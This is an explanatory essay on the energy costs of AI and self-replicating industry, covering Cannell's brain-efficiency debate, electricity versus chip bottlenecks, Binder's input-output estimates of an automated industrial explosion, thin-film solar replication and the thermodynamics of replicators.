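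Stiefel and Coggan reply to this kind of comparison that a machine must do as much computation as the brain, in whatever form, and that leaving out biological detail would save perhaps a factor of 1,000. They give little evidence for either claim. AI systems already write software and prove theorems on equipment that draws kilowatts, without simulating ion channels. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence. Even if they are right about that, one can still doubt that the missing abilities need billions of times more power.

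Whether an AI's electricity is cheap depends on how much computation it needs. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. An AI that needed 10^15 operations a second would draw about 0.7 kilowatts, and at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost 6 cents an hour. One that needed 10^21 would draw 700 megawatts and cost $57,000 an hour. Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes* puts the chance that matching the human brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second at less than 10%. Electricity would cost more than the US federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour, at a little over 10^17 operations a second, so people who dismiss electricity costs are assuming that the requirement is well below 10^17.

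### A small cost for one AI

Cannell's figure of 1 kilowatt per copy comes from a limit on memory. A 2021 graphics chip could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Holding the network takes about 1,000 chips, which together can run about 1,000 copies at once. The whole system draws about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy. Running only one copy would still require most of the equipment.

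Running many copies also saves energy, because they can share the work of fetching the network's connection strengths from memory. Cannell calculates that fetching all of them once would take nearly 3 kilojoules, so a single copy doing this a hundred times a second would use nearly 300 kilowatts for fetching alone. The brain avoids this by storing each connection strength in the synapse that uses it, so it only has to send neurons' outputs over long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connection strengths. He expects energy costs to push computers towards the same layout.

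In the comments on his essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimated that power and cooling for one such AI would cost about $2,000 a year, or 23 cents an hour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that this was negligible for a machine that could do a person's job, and that energy was therefore not a "taut constraint". Cannell accepted the point for early human-level AI but expected energy to become a larger part of the cost later.

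A commenter on the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argues that even if an AI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do the same work, its electricity would still cost much less than the local minimum wage. The arithmetic supports this, since a thousand brains' worth of power is 10 to 20 kilowatts, which costs $0.80 to $1.60 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The commenter also expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity to power them.

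Another reply compares brains with everything else that uses energy. A commenter called habryka points out under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that civilisation spends very little of its energy on running brains, so an AI could simply build itself a brain the size of a factory. Rough figures for the United States bear this out. At 20 watts each, 330 million brains use 6.6 gigawatts, or 0.2% of the country's energy. The food system uses about 500 gigawatts, not counting the sunlight on the crops. That is 1.5 kilowatts per person, so by this measure the country already spends more energy on feeding a worker than Cannell's AI would draw. (Food feeds the rest of the body too, which the AI would have to replace with a robot if the job was physical.)

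Robots are the main exception to the rule that one AI's power use hardly matters. Cannell notes that energy efficiency is extremely important for them, because a robot that works away from a socket has to carry its energy. A computer that draws 1 kilowatt would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours, even if the robot stood still, while a 10-watt computer could run for more than a week on the same charge. The robot could instead connect by radio to a computer elsewhere, but only where the link is fast and dependable.

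### A ceiling on the number of AIs

Cannell answers all these replies by arguing that a cost can be trivial for one AI and still limit how many there are. A billion AIs at 1 kilowatt each would draw a terawatt, which is nearly 30% of the average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity that the world generates.

| Number of AIs | At 10 watts each | At 1 kilowatt each | At 20 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|---|
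| 10 million | 0.1 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts | 200 gigawatts |
| 1 billion | 10 gigawatts | 1 terawatt | 20 terawatts |
| 10 billion | 100 gigawatts | 10 terawatts | 200 terawatts |

Only the 10-watt column stays comfortably within today's electricity supply in every row. If a 1-kilowatt AI ran on chips like the H100, the 207-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' central estimate would cut its power use to about 5 watts and raise the largest population that today's supply could run from 3.5 billion to about 720 billion.

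The ceiling matters for takeoff only if a dangerous AI needs to get near it. Cannell imagines a superintelligence with the combined brainpower of 10 billion people. At 10 kilowatts per person's worth of thought, it would need 100 terawatts, which no one could supply quickly. If nanotechnology made computers a million times more efficient, as he takes Yudkowsky's scenario to require, it would need only 100 megawatts. In this case, whether takeoff is sudden or slow depends on whether physics allows such a gain in efficiency.

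His critics doubt that an AI would need close to the brainpower of all humanity. Most people spend little time on research or strategy, and large groups coordinate badly. If the equivalent of 10 million people were enough, at the same 10 kilowatts each, the AI would need 100 gigawatts, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Cannell's energy argument fails at that scale, though he has other reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff.

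Self-improvement also does not require more efficient hardware. A reply to *Brain Efficiency* describes a takeoff that starts with better algorithms instead of better chips, and habryka made a similar objection to Cannell. Better algorithms would lower the energy needed for a given result without changing the energy per operation. Cannell expects some gains from better algorithms but thinks they are limited, and he admits that his case about software is softer and less quantitative than his case about hardware.

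### When electricity would become a large part of the cost

Electricity's share of the cost of AI computing depends mostly on how expensive chips are and how long they stay in use. In round numbers, a chip of the H100's generation costs $40,000 with its share of the server, network and building, draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and lasts five years. Ignoring interest and staff, the hardware costs $8,000 a year, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $980, or 11% of the total.

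Cannell gives two reasons to expect that share to rise. More efficient factories would make chips cheaper, and slower progress in chip design would keep them useful for longer. The table shows how much these changes would raise the share, and how much a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would then save if the chip's price and speed stayed the same.

| Cost of hardware per chip | Years in use | Electricity's share of cost | Total cost falls by a factor of |
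|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5 | 11% | 1.1 |
| $40,000 | 20 | 33% | 1.5 |
| $4,000 | 5 | 55% | 2.2 |
| $4,000 | 20 | 83% | 5.6 |

Efficiency matters little in the top row, which is closest to the present, but it determines most of the cost in the bottom row. If machines made other machines cheaply, the economy would be closer to the bottom row, and the cost of running AI would depend mainly on energy.

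The table understates what better chips are worth today, because a new generation usually does more computing per dollar as well as per joule. Most of the benefit to buyers comes from the extra computing per dollar, so it is easy to mistake general progress in chips for evidence that energy efficiency is what matters.

### Short of energy, or waiting for a connection?

In 2023, Cannell and his critics agreed that chips were a tighter limit than electricity. By Cannell's account, Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand high-end graphics chips a year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips draw 420 megawatts, less than half the output of a typical large power plant. Nvidia's output has since grown to millions a year. Five million such chips would need 7 gigawatts of new supply every year, which would be hard to provide in a few places at short notice.

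It is still only 0.2% of the electricity the world generates. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for only part of that. The world has enough fuel and sunlight to run a new site many times over. A developer who can't get power for one is usually waiting for power lines, transformers, turbines or permits.

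High electricity prices are a much smaller obstacle to AI than delays in getting power, and paying more can shorten a delay like this one. Power plants cost very roughly $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity, while the chips in the example above cost nearly $29,000 per kilowatt they draw. A chip that sits idle for a year loses $8,000 of its value, about eight times what a year's electricity would have cost. Its owner would do better to pay several times the normal price for power from on-site generators than to leave the chip switched off.

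Efficiency is also worth more when new power is delayed. Suppose a data centre has a grid connection of 100 megawatts and will not get a larger one for three years. If power is what limits its output, chips that do twice as much per joule would double that output for those three years, even though electricity is only about a tenth of its costs. This may be why buyers care so much about performance per watt, which Sandberg noted in 2015 often mattered more than performance per dollar, on the blog that carried the first version of *Energetics of the brain and AI*.

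At the time, Sandberg also wrote that computing's total energy use was barely changing, because efficiency and computing capacity were both doubling about every year and a half. Efficiency now grows more slowly than capacity. Cannell assumes that the output of AI computing triples every year, while the efficiency of graphics chips doubles only every 2.7 years. At those rates, the power that AI needs would grow 2.3-fold a year. Starting from 10 gigawatts, it would match the world's current electricity supply in about seven years. A hundredfold gain in efficiency on top of the existing trend would delay that by five and a half years.

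Growth at that pace is unlikely to last that long, since the chips alone would cost around $100 trillion. But the calculation shows how a shortage of connections could become a shortage of energy if AI's demand kept growing faster than anyone could build new supply.

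## How fast could machines copy themselves, and does energy set the pace?

A fully automated industrial economy could double about once a year using present manufacturing methods. Energy would be the slowest part to expand, but other heavy industries are slow too, so growth would be only about 30% faster even if energy were free. Energy would limit growth much more in an economy that ran on today's solar panels.

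Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) explains the method behind these estimates, which he develops in a longer series that starts with *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that AI can do all the work people do, in factories as well as offices, and asks how fast machines could then build more machines.

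### From purchases to a growth rate

Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, they list the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters buy and the aluminium that aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

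Suppose that an economy makes only machines, and that machines worth $100 turn out $80 of new ones a year. If production uses up $30 of them and another $10 replace machines that wear out, $40 is left over, so the economy can grow by 40% a year. In an economy with many industries, a similar equation has to balance for each product:

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

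The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate at which some mix of industries can balance all these equations at once, with nothing set aside for consumption. Binder calculates it from a matrix of how much of each product it takes to build and maintain the capital needed to produce a unit of every other product. Multiplying one particular mix of industries by the matrix keeps its proportions the same and scales it by a single number, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The growth rate is one divided by that eigenvalue.

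The table shows how the doubling time changes as the calculation becomes more realistic. In the first column of results, factories run day and night except when they stop for maintenance and tool changes. In the second, they never stop.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with normal stoppages | Doubling time with no stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and machines only, with free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
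| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| A typical model of how much people choose to consume | 26 months | 15 months |

The need to replace human workers with machines barely slows growth. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Computing costs even less. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight current graphics chips performs 30 times that. Because people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, the server could replace about 130 workers. It draws 12 kilowatts, or roughly 90 watts per worker replaced.

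Even if robots and computers cost nothing to build or run, the economy would grow only 8% faster. This result depends on how much computing is assumed to be needed to replace a worker, and plausible estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of 10,000. By Binder's figures, if robots cost ten times as much and each worker took ten times as much computing to replace, the economy would double in 18 months instead of 11. Growth would be about 40% slower, although Binder writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect it.

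### Changing what the economy makes, and how

No existing economy has the right mix of industries to grow this fast. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 4.7%. Building up those industries takes time. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and then only two more to double again.

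The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, putting 13% of US output into an automated sector doubles the economy's total output in about five years, while putting in 0.1% doubles it in about twelve, because most of the increase comes from the automated sector's own growth.

The calculation so far assumes that factories keep using today's methods, which suit an economy where labour is expensive. Factories without people need no offices, payroll systems or vehicles with drivers' cabs. They could also use lighter, shorter-lived equipment, copy the practices of the best-run plants, and use more robots in place of specialised machines. Together these changes would raise the maximum growth rate to about 1.3 or 1.4 a year, after allowing for delays.

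Some older production methods would help even more. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Manufacturers have since replaced workers with machines, so each unit of output now requires more equipment. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple machinery is uneconomical when wages are high, but it would be a good choice if robots were cheap and growth depended on how much equipment had to be built. In the series' model, 97 products comparable across the decades can each be made by the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. The series' central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

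Further improvements in productivity bring diminishing returns, because new factories take time to build. In the simplest case, capital that could grow at a rate a with no delay actually grows at a rate g, where

g = a × e^(−g × delay)

A six-month delay cuts capital's growth rate from 1 a year to 0.7. If the capital becomes ten times as productive, its growth rate rises less than fourfold, to 2.7, because each month of delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster.

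### Which industries hold growth back

The series also calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself. This includes output used indirectly. For example, replacing a power station takes electricity to make the steel and to make the machines that make the steel. The last column describes an economy that runs entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms.

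| Industry | Payback time with present fuels | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

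(The growth rates assume round-the-clock operation without offices and other capital that only people need, and ignore delays.)

An economy can't grow faster than its slowest industry could on its own, and it usually grows much more slowly because each industry has to supply all the others. With a payback time of 41 days, oil and gas alone could grow at a rate of 9 per year, but the whole economy would grow at only 1.15 per year.

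Energy is the slowest sector in both columns, but when Binder removes all energy costs from the model with present fuels, the maximum growth rate rises only about 30%, from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. The doubling time falls from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. Computing uses only part of the economy's energy, so even perfectly efficient computers would achieve only part of that 30% increase.

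Free energy would make much more difference to the solar-powered economy. The series gives no figure for this case, but the two economies would be almost the same if energy were free, so both should grow at about 1.5 a year, three times the solar economy's present maximum. Whether energy sets the pace therefore depends on the resources needed to build the energy supply. Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and that delay would slow a self-copying economy that relied on them.

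Readers argued over this limit in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. One pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can collect the energy to make more panels. Another replied that no law of physics requires this to take a year, and that it could take only a day or two, since some plants, such as duckweed, can double that quickly.

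### The minimum energy needed to make materials

One way to shorten the payback time is to make materials with less energy, but thermodynamics sets a minimum that better equipment can't lower. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least as much energy as the difference in chemical free energy between the ore and the metal. The table compares this minimum with the energy industry uses now.

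| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The middle column overstates the gap for aluminium because it counts the fuel burned to generate electricity instead of the electricity itself. The world's best plants use about twice the minimum energy to make iron and aluminium, and decades of effort have barely improved on this. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, and that equipment takes energy to build.

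The minimum energy needed to make copper is negative, because the sulphur in its ore releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than is needed to free the metal. In practice, most of the energy goes into crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Titanium also takes far more energy than the minimum, but every attempt to replace its present manufacturing process has failed.

A conventional computer uses around 10^8 times the Landauer limit, while industry makes its main bulk materials with only a few times the minimum energy. Making materials therefore has much less room to improve its energy efficiency than computing does. A growing economy can save far more energy by using less material than by making it more efficiently.

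### A solar farm as thin as plastic film

Binder's series describes a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. Its panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls and staples to the ground, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that manufacturers can deposit in thin coatings. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick and absorbs about 99% of the light it can use.

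A square metre of this film weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it generates as much energy as it took to make in 28 hours. A kilogram of film captures 400 watts and takes 41 MJ to make, compared with the 10 watts and 100 MJ assumed for a kilogram of machinery in the simple growth model at the start.

The rest of the system takes longer to repay. Copper cables gather the current, converters raise its voltage, aluminium lines carry it to the factories, and batteries store power for the night. For a system that transmits power 1,000 km and runs day and night, the energy cost per watt of average output is

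0.15 MJ (panels) + 0.57 MJ (cables, converters and lines) + 0.17 MJ (batteries) = 0.90 MJ

after rounding. Repaying this takes about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum to make, the payback time would be 3.4 days.

Making the solar cells more efficient would help only a little, because panels account for a sixth of the energy required. Moving the factories closer to the panels would help more.

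Factories also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because an aluminium smelter spreads the energy cost of its construction over decades of output. In a fast-growing economy, most smelters are new. If capital grows at a rate r, its average age is 1/r, so at 10% a day the average smelter has been working for only ten days. In this design, a smelting cell takes about 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. Adding up 36 such processes gives

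payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × r

where r is the growth rate per day. The growth rate is at most one divided by the payback time, so faster growth raises the payback time, which in turn limits growth. The two sides agree at a payback time of 18.7 days. About 8 of those days repay the factories, and the doubling time is 13 days.

Delays add a little more. If an economy doubles every 16 days, energy spent a week before it becomes useful counts as 35% more, because the economy could have grown by that much in the meantime. Most steps in the design take hours, but refining copper takes about a week, a new panel has to wait for sunrise, and the hottest furnaces take up to five weeks to build and warm up.

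| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, daytime power only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Factories beside the panels, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Factories 1,000 km away, daytime power only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Factories 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

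Over long distances, batteries save energy overall. Without them, a power line has to carry the full midday output and then stand idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal for the same average power.

No one has built such a system. Perovskite cells of this type are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but the design requires it to last a year. Binder also relied on Anthropic's Claude models to develop the design and to estimate the sizes and construction times of the factories. The conclusion that doubling could take weeks is more reliable than the exact numbers, since the energy required is spread over many components. With factories as capital-intensive as today's, the system with batteries and 1,000 km lines would still double in 32 days, not counting delays.

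### Why cheap panels beat durable ones

Ordinary solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their weight protects them from the weather. Binder's panels last only one year, because a fast-growing economy gains almost nothing from durability.

Suppose energy output doubles every year. A kilowatt-hour available next year is worth half as much as one available now, because the one available now can be used to build more panels. A panel that lasts for five doublings therefore provides 1 − 1/2^5, or 97%, of the value of one that lasts forever, so the shorter-lived panel is the better choice if it takes even 4% less energy to make. If output doubles every 16 days instead, five doublings take 80 days, well within the life of a panel that lasts one year.

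At 2% growth, output takes 35 years to double, so a panel that lasts five years provides only 9% of the value of one that lasts forever. Durable panels make sense now and would become wasteful only if growth sped up.

Rapid growth also favours components that can be made quickly or cheaply, even if they waste energy. The design uses batteries that turn iron ore into iron and back, and return only about 55% of the energy put into them. Lithium batteries return 85 to 90%, but need roughly ten times as much material for the energy they store. The converters use ordinary silicon because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly, even though silicon carbide would allow a core about a third of the weight.

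Reversible computers, which save power by using more hardware, are a poor fit for a fast-growing economy for the same reason.

### Estimates from factories, robots and rats

Davidson and Hadshar reached similar doubling times by simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. (The essay prints both figures as billions, but only trillions fit the size of the sector.) The essay shortens this estimate to a year or less, mainly because AI could run factories better.

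Its second method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At $100,000 each, robots would pay for themselves in five months. But today's robot prices reflect factory building costs spread over many years, and a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories almost immediately. Accounting for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and saving the cost of human planners and engineers brings it back to about one year.

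The first doublings would take about a year according to the main text, but "a few years" according to an appendix. Both methods, like Binder's, compare the value of capital with the value of what it produces. The three are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The input-output calculation also checks whether each industry could get the supplies it needs.

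Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* uses biology to estimate the fastest possible growth. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the essay suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter objects that evolution was under no pressure to produce the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. The comparison also leaves out that flies and rats eat food plants have already made, while an economy that supplies its own energy must build the collectors too.

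Another calculation in the essay extends past trends in manufacturing, in which costs halve after a certain number of doublings in production. At typical rates of improvement, robots would be doubling every few hours by the time the Earth could hold no more of them, and at the fastest rate they would double in less than a second. Doubling in less than a second is impossible for solar-powered machines. Binder's film would need almost nine hours at average output to generate the energy used to make it, even if making its materials took only the thermodynamic minimum. Thinner collectors could take less time, and the fastest photosynthetic microbes double in a couple of hours, but neither could double in less than a second.

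### A very inefficient machine that still copies itself

A machine with poor energy efficiency can still copy itself if an outside source supplies the energy. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposed molecular assembler that builds with carbon and hydrogen atoms and draws its power from sound waves. In theory, the chemical bonds in one copy require only about 0.22 nanojoules (nJ, 10^-9 joules). The assembler would receive between 14,200 and 56,800 nJ while making that copy, so its energy efficiency would be about 0.001%.

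Dividing the energy it receives by its power supply still gives a copying time of only about a million seconds, or 12 days. That is about as fast as Binder's solar economy, which uses energy far more efficiently.

Freitas and Merkle estimate that this inefficient copying process uses at least 3.8 × 10^12 joules per kilogram, around 40,000 times the 100 MJ in the simple growth model. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a kilogram would cost over $100,000. Because the copying takes only 12 days, each kilogram of assemblers has to receive 3.8 megawatts throughout. Supplying that power would take 95,000 square metres of the thin solar film, which would weigh about 9.5 tonnes. If the assemblers had to build that film and everything else they needed, the energy supply would quickly limit their growth.

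A few such machines in a laboratory could therefore double every 12 days at negligible electricity cost. A million tonnes of them would need almost 4 × 10^15 watts, about 200 times the world's current rate of energy use. Freitas and Merkle expect later designs to be much more efficient.

Forethought expects very small machines to replicate faster than large ones, because they have more surface area for their weight and can take in material more quickly. But if small machines had to store power overnight and send it across a continent, they would still need batteries and wires, and Binder expects their population to take weeks to double. If each machine could collect and use its energy on the spot, the thickness of the solar panels would be the main limit on growth, and the energy supply might double in several days.

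### Why growth might be slower

Input-output tables describe what is physically possible, not what people will choose to build. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, writes that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the growth rates as a forecast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a conditional claim, that physical output can double about once a year if machines can do all human work. It accepts that economists who expect slow growth may be right, but argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

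Partial automation could still allow a lot of growth. Binder argues that if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This would require displaced workers to learn the remaining tasks, which is plausible for routine factory work but much less so for specialised engineering.

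Another commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objects that the essay ignores raw materials, whose prices would soar, and Amdahl's law. Under that law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Input-output tables partly answer the objection, because they record what every industry needs from mines and wells. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if metal ores took up to three times as much equipment to extract, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 a year. Oil matters more, and cheap reserves would run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. The estimates assume that scarce elements don't run out first, and that assumption becomes less safe as the economy approaches the limits of a single planet.

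Weak demand could limit growth more than a shortage of materials. An economy growing at its maximum rate makes almost nothing but machines, energy and factories, and someone has to want them. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that an economy that reinvested only half of what it made would still double every 20 months. But a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings. After that, people would need another reason to keep growing the economy this fast, and Binder suggests competition. If two countries start with equal output and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have twice the output of the second in about two years.

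He gives a similar answer to those who expect governments to prevent such growth. Regulation will slow it, he argues, but a country that banned robot factories would soon fall behind one that allowed them, so a ban would have to hold everywhere. This is a strong reason to doubt a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker reason to expect fast growth in the near term, because a permissive country might have to start with little industry. A country with a thousandth of the world's industry would need ten doublings to match the rest, or about a decade at one doubling a year, even if it could import whatever it lacked.

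The objection most relevant to computing comes from a commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a copy of the first part of Binder's series, who had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck and thought that doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. Even so, the commenter doubts that this would prevent rapid growth. The tables partly support this view, giving computing a payback time of only ten days. But this figure measures how much computing it takes to expand computing, and leaves out the time a new chip factory needs to install and tune its machines. It also treats all semiconductors as one industry, although a handful of companies make the equipment for the most advanced ones.

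The series acknowledges that vehicles, robots and chips may limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics. If chips were the bottleneck, saving electricity would matter much less than getting more computing from each chip or making chips with simpler equipment. A factory would then add more to growth by producing twice as many slightly less energy-efficient chips than by producing the same number of very efficient ones.

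## Do living things win by being efficient or by being fast?

Fast growth usually wins when competitors share a food supply, even if it wastes much of the food. Efficient growth can win when each lineage keeps the food it saves, or when food arrives too slowly for faster eating to help. Most of the experimental evidence comes from microbes, which reproduce quickly enough for biologists to watch hundreds of generations compete.

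### The least heat a replicator must release

A replicator has to release some heat or entropy to grow at all, because copying must be more likely than its reverse. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, turned this into a formula. At the scale of atoms, any process can in principle run backwards, but the more heat it releases, the less likely that is. Suppose each replicator makes g copies of itself per hour, and each new copy has a chance δ per hour of turning back into exactly the materials that went into it. Then every act of copying must satisfy

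heat released ÷ kT + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(g/δ)

Internal entropy is the disorder of the replicator and its food, measured in units of k.

England first applies the formula to a strand of RNA, a less durable relative of DNA, that doubles every hour in the laboratory. An RNA bond lasts about four years in water, so each copy must release at least 10 kT of heat, and the copying reaction releases about 16 kT. A DNA bond lasts about 30 million years, so a DNA version would have to release 26 kT to double every hour, more than the reaction can provide. By this reasoning, a fragile replicator can grow faster than a durable one while releasing the same heat.

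England also applies the formula to *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes in a rich broth. He estimates the chance that two bacteria turn back into one by using the peptide bonds that hold proteins together. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would last about 600 years before breaking spontaneously. Dissolving a cell back into its food must be less likely than all these bonds breaking within one division time. This gives a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond. The measured heat is about 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum.

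This ratio is weak evidence about how fast cells could divide, although some people who doubt that nanotechnology could improve much on bacteria cite it as evidence that cells are already near a physical limit. In England's formula, halving the division time to ten minutes raises the minimum heat by only about 4%. Taken literally, the formula would let *E. coli* divide in less time than any chemical reaction takes, while giving off no more heat than it already does. England acknowledges that the bacterium might grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat, and expects its slowest reactions to limit its speed much more tightly.

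The ratio also depends on how one models a cell's disintegration. In the preprint *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England 2012), the bacterium released less than three times the minimum heat.

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's relation differently and judged that it rests on serious physics. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the physical framework but objects to this use of it, because the δ in the formula refers to the exact reverse of copying and replicators normally decay in other ways. For example, a bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen when it dies.

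Treating the reverse of copying as an ordinary death rate also leads to a contradiction. If each of n replicators copied at a fixed rate g and reverted at a fixed rate δ, each copy would have to produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. This minimum would rise without limit as the population grew, even though the chemistry of making one copy stayed the same. In the simplest copying reaction, a molecule X turns a molecule of raw material into another X. Reversing the reaction takes two X molecules, so the reversal rate grows with the square of the population.

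Kolchinsky also finds problems with the numbers. About one *E. coli* in 2,000 dies per generation. At that rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 kT for copying a whole bacterium, which is less than cells get from splitting one molecule of ATP, their main energy carrier. The bacterium actually produces more than 40 billion times as much. For RNA, England assumed that true reversal is slower than ordinary breakage in water. But when enough of the by-product of copying is present, reversal can remove a unit of RNA in about a minute, while breakage takes years.

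Kolchinsky's objection is convincing for real populations. Thermodynamics requires replicators to release some heat, but it does not in general require more efficient replicators to grow more slowly or faster ones to waste more energy. Any such tradeoff has to come from how particular organisms or machines work.

### How efficiently cells handle information

Cells assembling proteins come much closer to the Landauer limit than computers do. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) treat protein assembly as a computation in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, reads a genetic message and picks each amino acid from 20 kinds. The Landauer limit for choosing one of 20 is kT ln 20, or 12.4 zeptojoules (zJ). The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP per choice, which supply 317 zJ, about 26 times the limit.

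| Operation | Energy used | Minimum | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one amino acid to a protein | 317 zJ | 12.4 zJ | 26 |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 950 zJ | 5.7 zJ | 165 |
| One bit operation in a supercomputer | 527 million zJ | 2.9 zJ | 180 million |

(Kempes and colleagues describe the supercomputer's excess as about seven orders of magnitude, but their figures give eight.)

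Half of the ribosome's energy goes into attaching each amino acid to a carrier molecule and half into joining it to the protein. The ribosome therefore does construction as well as computation, and it does both remarkably efficiently. Part of its efficiency advantage over transistors probably comes from being slow, since a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second.

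A whole cell can be less energy-efficient than its ribosomes. For each amino acid that ends up in a new cell, the smallest bacteria use more than ten times the energy a ribosome uses to add one to a protein, because most of the protein they make only replaces damaged protein. Yeast, mammalian cells and the largest bacteria all use about as much as the ribosome does.

Kempes and colleagues caution that these figures don't prove that natural selection favoured efficient computing. Perhaps most chemical processes that could do the same job would be about as efficient. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to gather amino acids from the surrounding fluid, so the true minimum is higher and cells are closer to it than the table shows. It covers only making proteins and DNA. By an estimate they cite, synapses use between 100,000 and 100 million times the Landauer limit, so we can infer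 little about the rest of an organism from the efficiency of one part.

### Why speed often reduces yield

A microbe's growth rate depends on how fast it eats and on how much it builds from each unit of food:

growth rate = food taken up per hour × new cells built per unit of food

Biologists call the last quantity the yield. A cell that doubles its uptake but loses a third of its yield still grows a third faster. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains that the fastest metabolism therefore does not necessarily have the highest yield. Fast-growing yeast, for example, turns some of its sugar into alcohol instead of burning it completely.

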